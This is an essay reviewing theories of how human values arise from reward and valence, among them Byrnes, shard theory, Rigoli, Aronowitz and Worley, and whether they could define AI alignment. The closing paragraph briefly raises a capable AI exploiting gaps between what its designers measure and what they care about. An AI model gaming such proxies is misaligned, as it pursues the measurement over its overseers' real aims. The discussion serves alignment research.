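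This may explain why people enjoy play and curiosity for their own sake. It supports the claim that evolved rewards gave people some of their values, but it does not show that people value fitness itself. An AI that pursued human fitness would promote play only as training. The optimal reward function also depends on the range of environments, so rewards that suited our ancestors may be poorly suited to modern life.

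### Eight criteria and one clear failure

After a reviewer pointed out that his paper contained no evaluation, Sotala set out eight criteria for a model of human values and assessed his own model against them.

| Criterion | Sotala's assessment of his model |
|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Partly: it draws on research into morality and emotion, but would not have predicted that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgements |
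| Compatible with individual variation | Yes: different things reward different people |
| Testable | No: it is too unspecific to make novel predictions |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately: sociology, for example, is missing |
| Able to model all kinds of values | Yes: any concept can be a value |
| Able to model inner conflict and desires about desires | Partly: an addict's wish to quit can be negative affect around "being a drug user", but the model does not fully explain why the addict acts against it |
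| Able to model changing values | Yes: the brain constantly updates its value function |
| Able to extend values to new situations | Possibly: an AI could simulate the person in the new situation and estimate the reward |

The model meets the fifth criterion because it lets any concept be a value and carry any amount of affect, but this is also why it fails on testability, since no observation of what people value could contradict it. To make predictions, it would need to specify which rewards attach to which concepts, and how fast. Sotala finds the same fault in Sezener's proposal, in which any computer program might generate a person's rewards.

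### Thoughts that the brain keeps or drops

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, has described the mechanism in more detail. In Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023), valence means the pull that makes a person keep a thought and act on it, which is different from felt pleasantness. It belongs to thoughts, although it seems to belong to things. To someone who likes the moon, coolness seems to be a property of the moon itself, but her brain has merely learned to raise the valence of thoughts that involve it. His model has four steps:

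1. A thought occurs, such as "I'm going to get up".
2. Another part of the brain assigns the thought a valence, which is a single number.
3. If the number is positive, the thought stays, and the person will probably carry it out if it is a plan. If the number is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another, perhaps about staying in bed.
4. Sometimes an innate drive overrides the number, as when a hungry person starts to eat. The brain then corrects its future guesses in the direction of the drive's signal.

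Between such corrections, the brain relies on its guesses, and valence spreads backwards, much as value spread from the bread to the bakery counter. For example, someone who often finds a "like" on Twitter comes to find opening it attractive. Valence can also spread backwards entirely within a train of thought.

Byrnes illustrates this with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before his first bite, his brain had only a mild expectation. The taste then reached brainstem circuits that respond innately to such food, and they sent back a correction. From then on, the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" had a high valence, and so did thoughts that tend to precede eating it. An idle memory of the cake is slightly attractive, a possible plan to get some is more so, and a decision to phone the bakery is the most attractive of the three. Since the brain favours thoughts of higher valence,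 he moves from musing to planning to ordering.

A reader raised a problem with this last step. Vividly imagining the cake involves the concept of eating it much more strongly than finding a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs and milk. Yet finding the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the brain must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, because people can tell them apart, and that the brain learns early in life that plans turn out better. He has since revised his account so that it no longer depends on what the signal is. The difference between plans and fantasies matters for inferring values, since a person may enjoy imagining a quarrel with her boss without wanting to start one.

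The model implies that the same act can have several valences, depending on how the person describes it. "Going to the gym, as I resolved at New Year" may be attractive while "going to that loud, cold, smelly gym" is not. A utility function assigns one number to an outcome, regardless of its description. To build a utility function from valences, an AI would have to choose one description or average over those that come to the person's mind, and the person's own reasoning does not determine which it should do.

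Byrnes describes innate drives as small mechanisms, built by the genome, that produce certain signals in certain situations. They differ from goals, such as getting out of debt, which consist of learned concepts. A person can therefore value honesty without an inborn drive towards it. A drive to be liked and admired, repeatedly satisfied when others praise honest behaviour, could give the concept of honesty its valence.

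### Wanting a thing and wanting to want it

A smoker who wants to quit may find the thought of a cigarette appealing but dislike the thought of her own urge to smoke. A person's valence for X can thus differ from her valence for wanting or pursuing X. Byrnes calls a desire ego-dystonic if the person dislikes having it, and ego-syntonic if she likes having it.

Suppose a smoker's thought "a cigarette now", with attention to the taste and the relief, has a valence of +4, while the thought of herself giving in to a craving has a valence of −6. The sum is −2, which suggests that she will not smoke. But the thoughts usually occur at different moments, and if the first occurs alone, she smokes. This partly explains how people can act against desires they sincerely hold, which Sotala's model left open. It also means that an AI could not predict her behaviour from the valences alone, because it would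 need to know which thoughts will occur to her and when.

The values people profess depend heavily on the second kind of valence. Saying "I'm going to quit" is itself an action, and a person saying it is thinking about how she will appear to her listener. The discomfort of actually quitting lies in an indefinite future, so it contributes little to the valence of saying it. Byrnes therefore expects people to profess mostly socially approved values, such as caring for their families, even when they are completely sincere.

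Byrnes defines a person's values as whatever she would list if asked, and regards the question as mostly one of definition. By this definition, a bad friend can still value friendship. Byrnes's test is whether the friend feels guilty about his behaviour, denies it, makes excuses or avoids the subject. If he does none of these, he never valued friendship. The definition matters because an AI that acted on professed values might enforce an ideal that the smoker holds partly because it sounds good.

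### Is the valence of a thought a sum?

Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of a teddy bear on a bed would draw its valence from that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on beds, with weights that depend on what the person pays attention to. If this were true, values would be much easier to measure. For 1,000 concepts, an AI would have to learn 1,000 valences, but if every pair of concepts also had its own valence, it would have to learn 499,500 more.

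Simple sentences cause trouble for the proposal. Suppose a resident loves her town's theatre and hates its landfill site, and has these valences:

| | opens | closes |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre | +6 | −6 |
| The landfill site | −6 | +6 |

"The theatre opens" and "the landfill site closes" together contain the same four concepts, once each, as "the theatre closes" and "the landfill site opens". If valences simply add up, the two pairs must therefore have the same total. But the first pair comes to +12 and the second to −12, so no valences for the four concepts can produce the table. Adding fixed weights does not help, for the same reason. If the weights may change from one thought to the next, a sum can fit the table, but only because of the changing weights, which the model does not specify.

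Byrnes acknowledges apparent counterexamples of this sort. Someone who hates an organisation will like the thought of fighting it, even though the thought involves the organisation. He replies that "the organisation as the target of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with positive valence. In the same way, "the landfill site closes" could be one concept worth +6. But if any combination can count as a new concept whenever the valences don't add up, no example could disprove the claim that they do. A reader made this objection, and Byrnes agreed that he had not justified the claim. He declines to publish his ideas about how the brain forms concepts because he believes such details could help people build dangerous AI. He would be satisfied with a weaker claim, that valence is roughly additive in some circumstances.

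Byrnes regards the valence of a broad concept as a rule of thumb, not a judgement about anything in particular, so even an accurate list of concept valences would need careful handling. He and a friend mostly agree about specific economic policies, but the word "capitalism" appeals to him and repels his friend, largely because they apply it to different things. Someone who feels warmly about "religion" would probably reject many religious practices on a closer look. Sotala, by contrast, holds that a concept with strong affect is a value. If Byrnes is right, an AI that promoted whatever falls under a person's favourite concepts would often do things that the person would condemn on learning the details.

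### Habits of decision, or ideas from the culture

Shard theory, developed by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, starts with influences on decisions, whereas Sotala and Byrnes both start with a valued concept. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes a value as a "shard", an influence on decision-making that rewarding events have formed and that certain contexts activate. When a friend smiles, a person's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke or to meet. This forms a friendship shard, which prompts the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.

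On this theory, a person has many shards and may have no overall ranking, since different contexts activate different shards. The theory can therefore treat inconsistent choices as normal, and CHAI reports that it explains a range of human biases and quirks. The context that activates a friendship shard must include thinking of the friend as well as being near them, because people write to friends who have moved abroad and keep promises to friends who have died. This addition brings shards closer to the valued concepts of the other two models.

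Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives reward a smaller role, arguing that human values are primarily linguistic concepts that people absorb from their culture. The brain learns to predict what it sees and hears, much as a language model does. Because people constantly discuss and judge behaviour, it forms concepts such as justice whether or not they bring any reward. Reward attaches to these concepts afterwards, through praise, blame and association with words like "good". Millidge thinks these concepts matter most when people are fed and safe, because strong bodily rewards are then rare and people rely instead on their culture's idea of what someone in their position should do.

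His account explains why a book or a conversation can change a person's values quickly. New information rearranges the person's concepts, and a concept that moves closer to one they already like takes on some of its appeal. Political slogans work this way when they repeatedly pair two unrelated causes.

Byrnes has two main objections. First, people who are neither hungry nor cold still care about their social status, and he considers impressing friends an inborn reward in the same sense as eating when hungry. Second, he sees no reason to single out words, because a person may value only one of a word's two meanings, and people often struggle to put their values into words. Millidge largely conceded the second point, explaining that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts of the kind language shapes.

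Byrnes and Millidge still disagree about how much of human behaviour social rewards explain directly. Byrnes suspects that social drives first led him to think it good to act with integrity, but he concedes that he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain that nobody would find out. Neither explains exactly how a value becomes independent of social rewards in this way. Millidge concludes, encouragingly for AI, that systems trained on human writing will form human-like concepts of value anyway. But he is much less certain that further training can make a system care about those concepts, and on Byrnes's account the text does not contain the drives that make people care.

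### One aim for every context

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, gives a more exact account of how a means becomes an end, distinguishing three levels of value. Basic values are experiences with an inborn affective quality, such as food, pain or admiration. Contextual values are actions or things that predict basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general aims or rules, such as "conquer land" or "be honest", that lead to basic values across many settings.

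His example is Alexander the Great, choosing between a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each aim prescribes an action in each setting, and each action has some probability of bringing a basic reward:

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
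| Agora (public square) | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |

In Rigoli's model the brain assumes that it will obtain a reward and infers which aim would best account for it, using Bayes' rule:

P(aim | reward) ∝ P(aim) × P(reward | aim).

If the three settings are equally likely, the probability of a reward is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.73, for conquest and about 0.37 for each of the other aims. If the aims also start out equally probable, the inference gives conquest 50% and the others 25% each. Rigoli reports 70%, 10% and 20%, so he must have used unequal starting probabilities, but he does not state them.

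Alexander then pursues conquest everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that the brain works this way because following one aim takes less effort than recalculating in every setting. He compares the change from means to end with experiments in which animals learn that a token predicts food, and will then work for the token even if that work never leads to food. This suggests why values might outlast their rewards, though the model assumes the change rather than deriving it.

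Motivation and mood depend on the same reward probabilities in different ways. A person pursues an aim more vigorously when it has a larger share of the total probability across all their options, while their mood depends on how often that aim brings rewards. Suppose a believer expects a life of penance to bring a reward with a probability of 0.2, and two alternatives with a probability of 0.01 each. Penance has 0.2/0.22, or 91%, of the total, so the believer pursues it wholeheartedly, but is often miserable because the probability of a reward is still low. An AI that judged commitment by mood would badly underestimate how much penance matters to this person.

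Rigoli also accounts for temptation. Sights and smells that bring the palace to mind give its rewards more weight, and he reports that Alexander then switches to luxury. His published numbers do not produce this switch if the aims and settings start out equally likely. Palace cues are present 90% of the time in the palace and 20% of the time elsewhere, so encountering them lowers conquest from 50% to 39% and raises luxury from 25% to 34%. Luxury would overtake conquest if the cues were present only 5% of the time elsewhere, so the idea works only for cues that are specific enough to the palace.

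Rigoli acknowledges that his model reduces all basic values to reward or punishment, so it cannot distinguish admiration from a good meal. He also leaves open whether only the strongest aim motivates a person or every aim does in proportion to its probability. An AI advising Alexander would need to know which is true, because it should ignore philosophy in the first case and leave some time for it in the second. The AI would make a worse mistake if it served his basic values directly. Alexander now wants the land, even if conquest became attractive because it brought him admiration, which a hired crowd might supply more safely.

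### Values in the questions people ask

All these models attach values to things a person has already distinguished, such as concepts, thoughts or aims. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the distinctions themselves contain values. In reinforcement learning, the learner must divide the world into states and actions, a division called its state space, before reward and value numbers are assigned.

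Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha's choices, feelings and opinions are all secular. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her former way of life, because its values survive in how she divides up her options.

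Aronowitz argues that a person's state space does more than reflect what they value or used to value, though she accepts that rewards determine the state space of some artificial agents. If engineers design one robot to walk through a hedge maze and another to trim the hedges, they can work out from the robots' rewards that the first needs to represent a floor plan and the second the height of the hedges. In people, she says, the divisions between states have other sources and contain information that current rewards do not. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use one verb for the whole movement. When participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, French speakers tended to mark the changes of direction and German speakers did not.

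This experiment supports Aronowitz's claim that state spaces have sources other than reward, but it hardly shows that French speakers value changes of direction. Some divisions are just habits, and she needs a way to tell these from divisions that express a value. She also knows of no study that has tested whether past values persist in people's state spaces, as they do in Masha's case.

Her argument is more convincing about action. Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows, which birds fly into. He divides the options into single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. Suppose the four kinds of window would kill these numbers of birds:

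| | Clear | Coated |
|---|---|---|
| Single glazing | 10 | 2 |
| Double glazing | 8 | 1 |

Single glazing kills 6 birds on average and double glazing kills 4.5, so he orders double glazing. The shop delivers a clear set, which kills 8. If he had cared just as much about each bird but grouped the options by coating instead of by single or double glazing, his windows would have killed 2 at most.

If Hamza always plans this way, a theory based on reward alone implies that he values birds fully and thinks about windows badly, so he should change how he thinks. Aronowitz considers him ambivalent, and allows that he might resolve the conflict by changing either how he thinks or what he cares about. In her reverse case, Zaid does not care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what harms them. On her view, the habit gives him some reason to start caring, though she is unsure whether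 readers will find this intuitive.

An AI that measured every reward and value in Masha's brain but planned her meals using its own categories might never ask whether a food is meat or dairy. She loses nothing if asking that question is only a habit, but if Aronowitz is right, the AI has left out something she still partly values, and its measurements would not show the loss.

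## Values as an aggregate of valence signals

Even with a full record of the valence signals in someone's brain, an AI would need a rule for turning them into a ranking of possible worlds. Worley proposes one in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* and states it mathematically so that vagueness would not obscure errors in the theory. A flaw might lie in the core idea, that the brain constructs values from valence, or only in this first version of the model. Some flaws can be fixed with little more than an extra symbol, while others would remain in any model that builds values from valence.

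### Three accounts of valence and value

Worley starts from *Valence and Value* (Carruthers, 2018), which argued that the valence of pains, pleasures, emotions and moods is a single natural kind and seems to play a fundamental part in motivating all intentional action. That leaves open how valence relates to value. For example, a woman may feel pleased when a colleague praises her report without having read it.

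- On Carruthers's representational account, valence represents things as good or bad. Her pleasure represents something good that isn't there, so it is a mistake.
- On the hedonic account, valence is a quality of experience, and value is simply that quality. Her pleasure is good whatever caused it.
- On Worley's constructive account, value is what the brain computes from many valence signals. Her pleasure is one input, and the worth of the compliment to her also depends on others, such as a slight unease about flattery.

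Worley thinks the representational account gets the explanation backwards, because it explains a simple signal by a more complicated value. The hedonic account leaves no room for any computation between signal and value, but Worley defends it against Carruthers's objections. Worley argues that simple signals can interact to produce behaviour that looks nothing like them, just as planets that circle the sun in one direction can seem from Earth to move backwards. This comparison makes the theory look stronger than it is, because astronomers could calculate from the orbits when a planet would appear to reverse, whereas nobody can yet calculate a human value from valence signals.

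There is also evidence that values influence valence. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) reviews experiments in which beliefs raise or lower valence. For instance, people enjoy a wine more if they expect it to be good, and find a smell worse if they expect body odour. If a man enjoys a dull concert because he believes in supporting local musicians, his enjoyment comes partly from a value he already holds. Worley could answer that earlier valences produced this belief. That would explain how the man came to hold it, but the constructive account needs to explain what his values consist of now.

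In Carruthers's current version of the representational account, valence represents adaptive value, roughly what helps or harms an organism's survival and reproduction. An AI that used this standard to correct people's mistaken feelings might reach the awkward conclusion that a couple who are delighted to have no children are wrong about their own lives. Carruthers does not propose this use, since his theory explains what valence is and leaves open what anyone should aim for.

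In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) defends a fourth account, which Worley does not consider, that an unpleasant experience is a command to get less of itself and a pleasant one is a command to get more of itself. Carruthers replies that valence must represent value even if it also commands, because it reliably carries information about adaptive value, which explains why decision-making and learning came to rely on it. He adds that if valence underlies all decisions, as some believe, the command theory implies that people make every decision in order to get experiences for themselves.

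Worley's equations could stay the same on all four accounts, which differ on whether an AI that raised the equations' final output would have achieved anything worthwhile.

### The model in symbols

Let X be the set of all possible world states, and H(x) the state x as a person H perceives it. Worley pictures the brain as a collection of control systems, each of which, like a thermostat, compares some quantity with a target and sends a signal. Each system has a valence function v that turns the perceived state into a real number. An aggregation function α then turns all these numbers into one:

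π(x) = α(v₁(H(x)), v₂(H(x)), …, vₙ(H(x))).

Worley calls π the preference function. The person finds x at least as good as y exactly when π(x) ≥ π(y). Because π assigns every state a number, this ranking is always a weak order.

The definition of alignment compares π with the AI's utility function U. Person and AI are aligned if, for all states x and y in X,

π(x) ≥ π(y) ⟺ U(x) ≥ U(y).

The double arrow means that each side holds whenever the other does, so the AI must rank every pair of states just as the person does, including ties.

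Worley gives every valence function the whole perceived state H(x) as input because everything in the world is connected, although a real control system would ignore most of it. He is unsure whether the model needs H(x), since the valence functions could work directly on the world states X. The choice matters because a person cannot tell a perfect deception from the truth, so a ranking based on perceived states would treat the two as equally good.

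### Sum, minimum or something else

Worley does not specify α. Suppose a man has only two valence functions, one for company and one for bodily comfort, and is deciding how to spend a rainy evening. Walking to dinner with friends would give him valences of 6 and −2, and staying in with a book would give him 2 and 1.

| Rule for α | Dinner (6, −2) | Book (2, 1) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | Dinner |
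| Minimum | −2 | 1 | Book |
| Sum, with negative valence counted twice | 2 | 3 | Book |

The signals are the same in every row, so the rule alone determines whether he would rather go out. An AI that used the minimum for everyone would try to prevent very bad signals, even if people had little else that was good in their lives.

The third row has become more relevant since Worley wrote. In 2018, Carruthers placed good and bad feelings on a single continuum. By 2023, he held that largely separate brain networks process them, so they are two kinds of magnitude. People can compare them and trade them off, but they do not lie on one line with a midpoint. If so, anyone building the model must specify how much pleasure offsets a given amount of pain, and can't simply count pain as negative pleasure.

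Leaving α open also weakens the model as a theory. Worley requires only that α turn a list of numbers into one number, so a function that ranks more painful states higher would qualify. If no two perceived states produce the same list of valences, then some α yields any given ranking of those states that a utility function can represent. The equation therefore rules out only the possibility that someone values two states differently when they produce the same valences. Worley set out to remove this kind of vagueness, which is close to the fault that Sotala found in his own model.

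Part of the gap is easy to fill. A first condition on α could be that if no valence is lower in x than in y, then x must not rank below y. This excludes the function that favours pain but allows all three rules in the table. A second condition could be that signals with the same value in both states must not affect how the two compare. The minimum fails this test: if the man also has a toothache with a valence of −5 wherever he goes, both evenings score −5 and the choice between them disappears. Debreu showed that if there are at least three signals and the ranking is continuous, a condition of the second sort reduces the possibilities to sums of the form

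f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) + … + fₙ(vₙ).

Researchers would then have to find only one curve for each signal.

But it is unclear whether people meet the second condition. A bad enough toothache can make someone indifferent to where they have dinner. Worley could reply that the toothache changes the valence of the dinner, since every valence function takes the whole state as input. In that case, any interaction could be attributed to either the valence functions or α, and only an independent way of measuring valences could determine which is responsible.

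If brains do aggregate valences, neuroscientists may one day discover how, though Hayden and Niv's doubts about a common currency apply here too. Even then, a description of the rule would not show that an AI ought to follow it. Suppose that during a depression, a woman's brain begins to count every negative signal twice, and she stops seeing her friends. If her values are whatever α yields, the illness has changed them, and the AI should help her stay at home. If the AI should instead use the α she had before, someone has judged that the earlier rule is the right one. The model contains no basis for that judgement, and neuroscience, to which Worley hoped to leave the hard questions, cannot provide one.

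### What the alignment condition allows

Both directions of the double arrow matter. Suppose someone kept only one of them:

π(x) ≥ π(y) ⟹ U(x) ≥ U(y).

If alignment required only that π(x) ≥ π(y) implies U(x) ≥ U(y), where π represents the person's preferences and U the AI's, an AI that assigned 0 to every state would count as aligned with everyone, because 0 ≥ 0 is always true. It would have no preferences between states. The converse, that U(x) ≥ U(y) implies π(x) ≥ π(y), is more useful by itself. It requires the AI to strictly prefer one state to another whenever the person does, and lets the AI rank the states either way when the person is indifferent. This might even improve on Worley's version, in which the AI may not prefer one of two states between which the person is indifferent.

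The condition is also symmetrical, so it holds whether designers have fitted the AI to the person or the AI has changed the person's ranking to match its own. It therefore needs a further clause specifying which one has to adapt.

A more serious gap concerns risk. Suppose there are three possible futures, and that π and U rank them in the same order:

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Average of worst and best |
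|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (π) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| AI (U) | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The person and the AI are aligned by Worley's definition. But if both go by expected value, they disagree about whether to toss a coin between the worst and best futures or settle for the middle one. The coin toss is worth 5 to each of them. The person would take it because they value the middle future at only 1, while the AI would choose the middle future, which it values at 9. The opposite case is more alarming. If the middle future is a comfortable continuation of the present, which people value at 9 and the AI at 1, the AI would toss the coin and risk the worst future. An AI chooses between actions with uncertain results, and rarely between world states themselves, so the definition doesn't determine most of its decisions.

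A standard repair is to require that U = aπ + b for some numbers a and b, with a greater than 0. The AI's numbers can then differ from the person's only in scale and zero point, so all averages compare in the same way. The repair works only if differences in valence have the same meaning as differences in utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are derived from choices between gambles, and valences measured from a person's neurons are not guaranteed to agree with them. For example, she might feel ten times as good in the best future as in the middle one and still refuse the coin toss.

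Alternatively, π could also rank gambles, since people have feelings about prospects too. But these feelings often violate the axioms of expected utility. Many people would pay far more to raise their chance of surviving an operation from 99% to 100% than from 50% to 51%. An AI that maximises expected utility could not match such a ranking with any U. Worley adopted the weak order because it suits expected utility theory, so people whose feelings about risk do not fit that theory are a problem for the idea as well as the notation.

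### A complete ranking with no clock

One of Worley's own two worries about the model is that it ranks every possible state, which no finite mind could do. If a world state consisted of only 300 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Worley isn't sure whether this completeness is a strength, because the theory of rational choice requires it, or a flaw, because it adds more order than any human computes. He suggests that an additional mechanism could describe the part of π that a person computes.

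An AI could also avoid the problem by comparing only the options in front of it, but this would not change what the numbers represent. A given person has never thought about most possible states, so their valences are those that her brain would generate if she perceived them. These depend on how she came to perceive the states. Someone who woke up tomorrow in a city without private cars might be appalled, while someone who had moved there gradually might love it. Neither reaction is the valence of the city, and the model has no rule for choosing between them.

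Worley's other worry is that the model leaves out time. It assumes a person can survey all states and find the best one instantly, but in reality the world changes before she finishes thinking. It also doesn't describe persistent values, ideal values, or what makes someone the same person over time. Worley suspects that these may not be real limitations, since people might read persistent values into their experience afterwards.

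If we add a time to the function, so that πₜ is the ranking at time t, the alignment condition has to specify which time counts. Suppose a man at ten in the evening ranks an evening with three glasses of wine above one with two, and at seven the next morning he reverses the ranking. No single U can match both rankings. Making states depend on their history, as Armstrong does, does not help, because both rankings concern the same evening.

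A reader of Worley's post found a related ambiguity by imagining a button that pumps heroin into the brain. Most people would refuse to press it, though they might crave the drug if they had grown up on it. Suppose being in the drugged state has a valence of 50 and the thought of it now has a valence of −8. Worley defines valence as what the brain generates when it is in a perceived state, so the drugged state gets 50 and ranks near the top. *Valence & Normativity*, by Byrnes, assigns valence to thoughts, so the relevant figure is −8.

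The reader concluded that people do not optimise valence. Valence trained their preferences, which now include refusing the drug, so anyone who wants to know those preferences still has to study behaviour and faces the same philosophical problems. Worley replied that a detailed model of the brain would at least let researchers assume less about what counts as valuing something. That seems right, but even a small assumption can have large effects. Choosing 50 or −8 determines whether the AI offers people heroin, and a brain scan could confirm both numbers without showing which to use.

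### Valence as falling prediction error

The model takes valences as given. To explain where they come from, Worley turns to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting on the world. Unlike a reward prediction error, this sensory error only measures how wrong the prediction was, not whether things went better or worse than expected. Worley adds a direction in a reply to another reader, where he says that positive valence comes from minimising prediction error, by which he means a signal that a control system is moving towards its set point.

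Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli had published an exact version of this idea in 2013. They used free energy, F, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise of the sensory input, where surprise means the negative logarithm of how probable the brain took that input to be. They defined valence as the rate at which F falls:

valence = −dF/dt.

On this definition, growing errors feel bad. They also make the agent learn faster, which is useful because growing errors suggest that the world has changed.

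The definition does not fit easily with Worley's model, as a short series of moments shows.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy F | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fall since the moment before | – | 5 | 0 | 3 |

F is 4 at both the second and the third moment, but the valence is 5 at one and 0 at the other. A valence function that takes in only the present state could not produce both numbers. Worley can solve this by including a person's history in the state, but adding up the valences then causes a second problem. Their total over any period is F at the start minus F at the end, here 9 − 1 = 8. The total is therefore 0 both for someone who is miserable for years, with F constant at 9, and for someone who is content for years, with F constant at 1.

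If the AI instead looked for the single moment with the highest valence, it would choose the moment of greatest relief, and it could create relief by first making things worse. For example, raising F from 1 to 9 and then lowering it back to 1 gives valences of −8 and then +8. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, discounting made a similar detour unattractive to the sodium-deprived rat. An AI could avoid both problems by ranking states by F itself, but then a state's value would no longer be an aggregate of valences, at least as Joffily and Coricelli define them.

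Casper Hesp and colleagues published a model in 2021 that connects valence with confidence. Their simulated agent estimates how well its model of its own actions is working, and its valence rises and falls with changes in this estimate. They placed the agent in a T-shaped maze, let it learn where the reward was, and then reversed the arrangement. Its valence fell as its plans stopped working. This valence indicates how sure an agent is of what to do, which is only loosely related to how well its life is going. A prisoner settling into a strict routine might score higher than a scientist struggling with a fascinating problem. Both papers rely on simulations, so they show that such signals could help a learner, but not that human feelings follow them.

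A well-known objection to theories of this kind is that an agent that only wants to avoid prediction errors should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in the room would surprise it. The usual answer, which Worley also gives, is that evolution has fixed some of the brain's predictions. For example, if the brain always predicts being fed, hunger produces an error that only food removes.

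This answer keeps people out of the dark room, but it takes away most of what the theory claimed. For any list of rewards r(o) for a finite number of outcomes o, it is possible to write down matching predictions:

p(o) = e^(r(o)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of an outcome is then −ln p(o) = ln Z − r(o), so the least surprising outcome is always the most rewarding one. Suppose being fed has a reward of 5 and being hungry has a reward of 0. The agent then has to predict with a probability of 99.3% that it will be fed. Its surprise is 0.007 if it is fed and 5.007 if it is hungry, and the difference is exactly the 5 units of reward that went in. Any goal at all can take the form of a prediction in this way, including a goal of sitting in dark rooms.

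Readers of Worley's earlier writing on the subject made the same point less formally. One observed that if a system cannot revise a prediction and has to change the world to fit it, the prediction is really an intention. Worley agreed that "set point" was the clearer term. Another reader accepted that values could always take the form of predictions, but doubted that anyone could have worked out human values from the idea of minimising errors. Engineers often give reinforcement learning programs a bonus for reaching unpredictable states to make them explore, and evolution may well have given animals a similar bonus. People can also seem to like predictability more than they do, since someone who eats the same few dishes every week may simply like those dishes.

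Worley responded that some control systems expect surprise and send a positive signal when it occurs. This explains the love of variety, but a suitable set point could explain any taste. The specific content of human values would lie in the set points, which the theory does not list.

The same reader also pointed out that people treat predictions and wishes differently when they plan. A farmer who predicts rain leaves the irrigation off, while one who hopes for rain keeps the pump ready. A theory that counts both as predictions has to explain why people separate them. Worley's tentative explanation was that people observe goals through the actions they generate and beliefs as something internal. But beliefs also lead to actions, as when the first farmer leaves the irrigation off.

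The philosopher William Ratoff uses predictive processing to argue for optimism about AI. He argues that people's goals consist in minimising prediction error, that AI systems will probably work the same way, and that the usual view of intelligence and goals as separate is therefore wrong. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) disputes this. It grants that an AI that only predicted and imitated average human behaviour might be safe, but says such an AI would add little to a world that already has many average humans. It locates the danger in AI systems that can have arbitrary goals, since almost none of the possible goals are friendly to people. The equation for p(o) supports this reply, because an AI that minimises prediction error can have any goal that its designers or its training build into its fixed predictions.

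### The research agenda and its critics

Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) places these ideas in a larger programme. Its first premise is that building an aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, though not of their content. Its second is that people cannot rely on an AI to discover that structure, because they would need to understand it themselves to check the answer.

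The agenda also redefines values as the inputs to the process that generates a person's decisions, and preferences as patterns that an observer finds in the resulting actions. Worley's best guess is that the inputs are valences, and his more specific guess is that minimising prediction error is the right model of them. His earlier post used "values" and "preferences" interchangeably and defined alignment as a match between rankings. Under the new definitions, a ranking results from values, so an AI could match it perfectly without sharing the process that produced it. If a woman made peace with her estranged sister, her ranking would change, but an AI with a fixed U would keep helping her avoid the sister. The alignment condition would have to apply again after every such change, or cover the process as well as the ranking.

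One reader, replying to the agenda point by point, agreed that people are confused about values and found it plausible that the brain uses a single measure, valence, to rate most decisions. But the reader denied that this makes valence the same thing as human values. On this view, when people talk about values, tastes and intentions, they describe a person at a higher level than neurons or decision processes, as "she loves jazz" summarises much of what someone does and says. The reader argued that an AI should learn values at that higher level, so the remaining problem isn't one for neuroscience. Worley conceded that it isn't only one for neuroscience, but held that the higher level is insufficient on its own.

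The objection is convincing about the word "values", but weaker against using valence as evidence, because knowing how a pattern arises can help predict how it will continue, as the case of the landowners and the aeroplane suggested. The reader also rejected the second premise, arguing that if an AI learns values through a trustworthy process, nobody needs to verify the structure it finds. This moves the demand for precision from values to the learning process, and someone would still have to say what makes that process trustworthy.

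A writer for the *Alignment Newsletter* questioned whether alignment requires a theory of values, arguing that friends are broadly aligned with one another even though they are as confused about values as everyone else. Worley thought this works only because people are not very effective. He expected that making a friend ten times as intelligent would be bad on balance, because small errors about what is good would no longer be obscured by general confusion. His examples of well-meant plans that power made worse were Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of industries.

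The critic did not share the intuition and asked whether Worley would then prefer his friends to be less intelligent. Worley accepted much of this, saying that humanity would probably be safer from itself if people were less intelligent. The examples give little support to either side, because historians can dispute how well-meaning these rulers were, and none of them had the tenfold intelligence with which they might have seen their mistakes. Friendship is also an imperfect model for AI, since friends share most of the drives and experiences that would have to be written down in a formal theory.

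The critic also asked why it should be easier to model the process that generates values than the values themselves, when most people find it much easier to understand other people than evolution. Worley agreed that modeling the process is harder. He wants to try anyway because a very capable AI would exploit any gap between what its designers measure and what they care about, and he expects that gap to be smaller when they measure something closer to the source of values.

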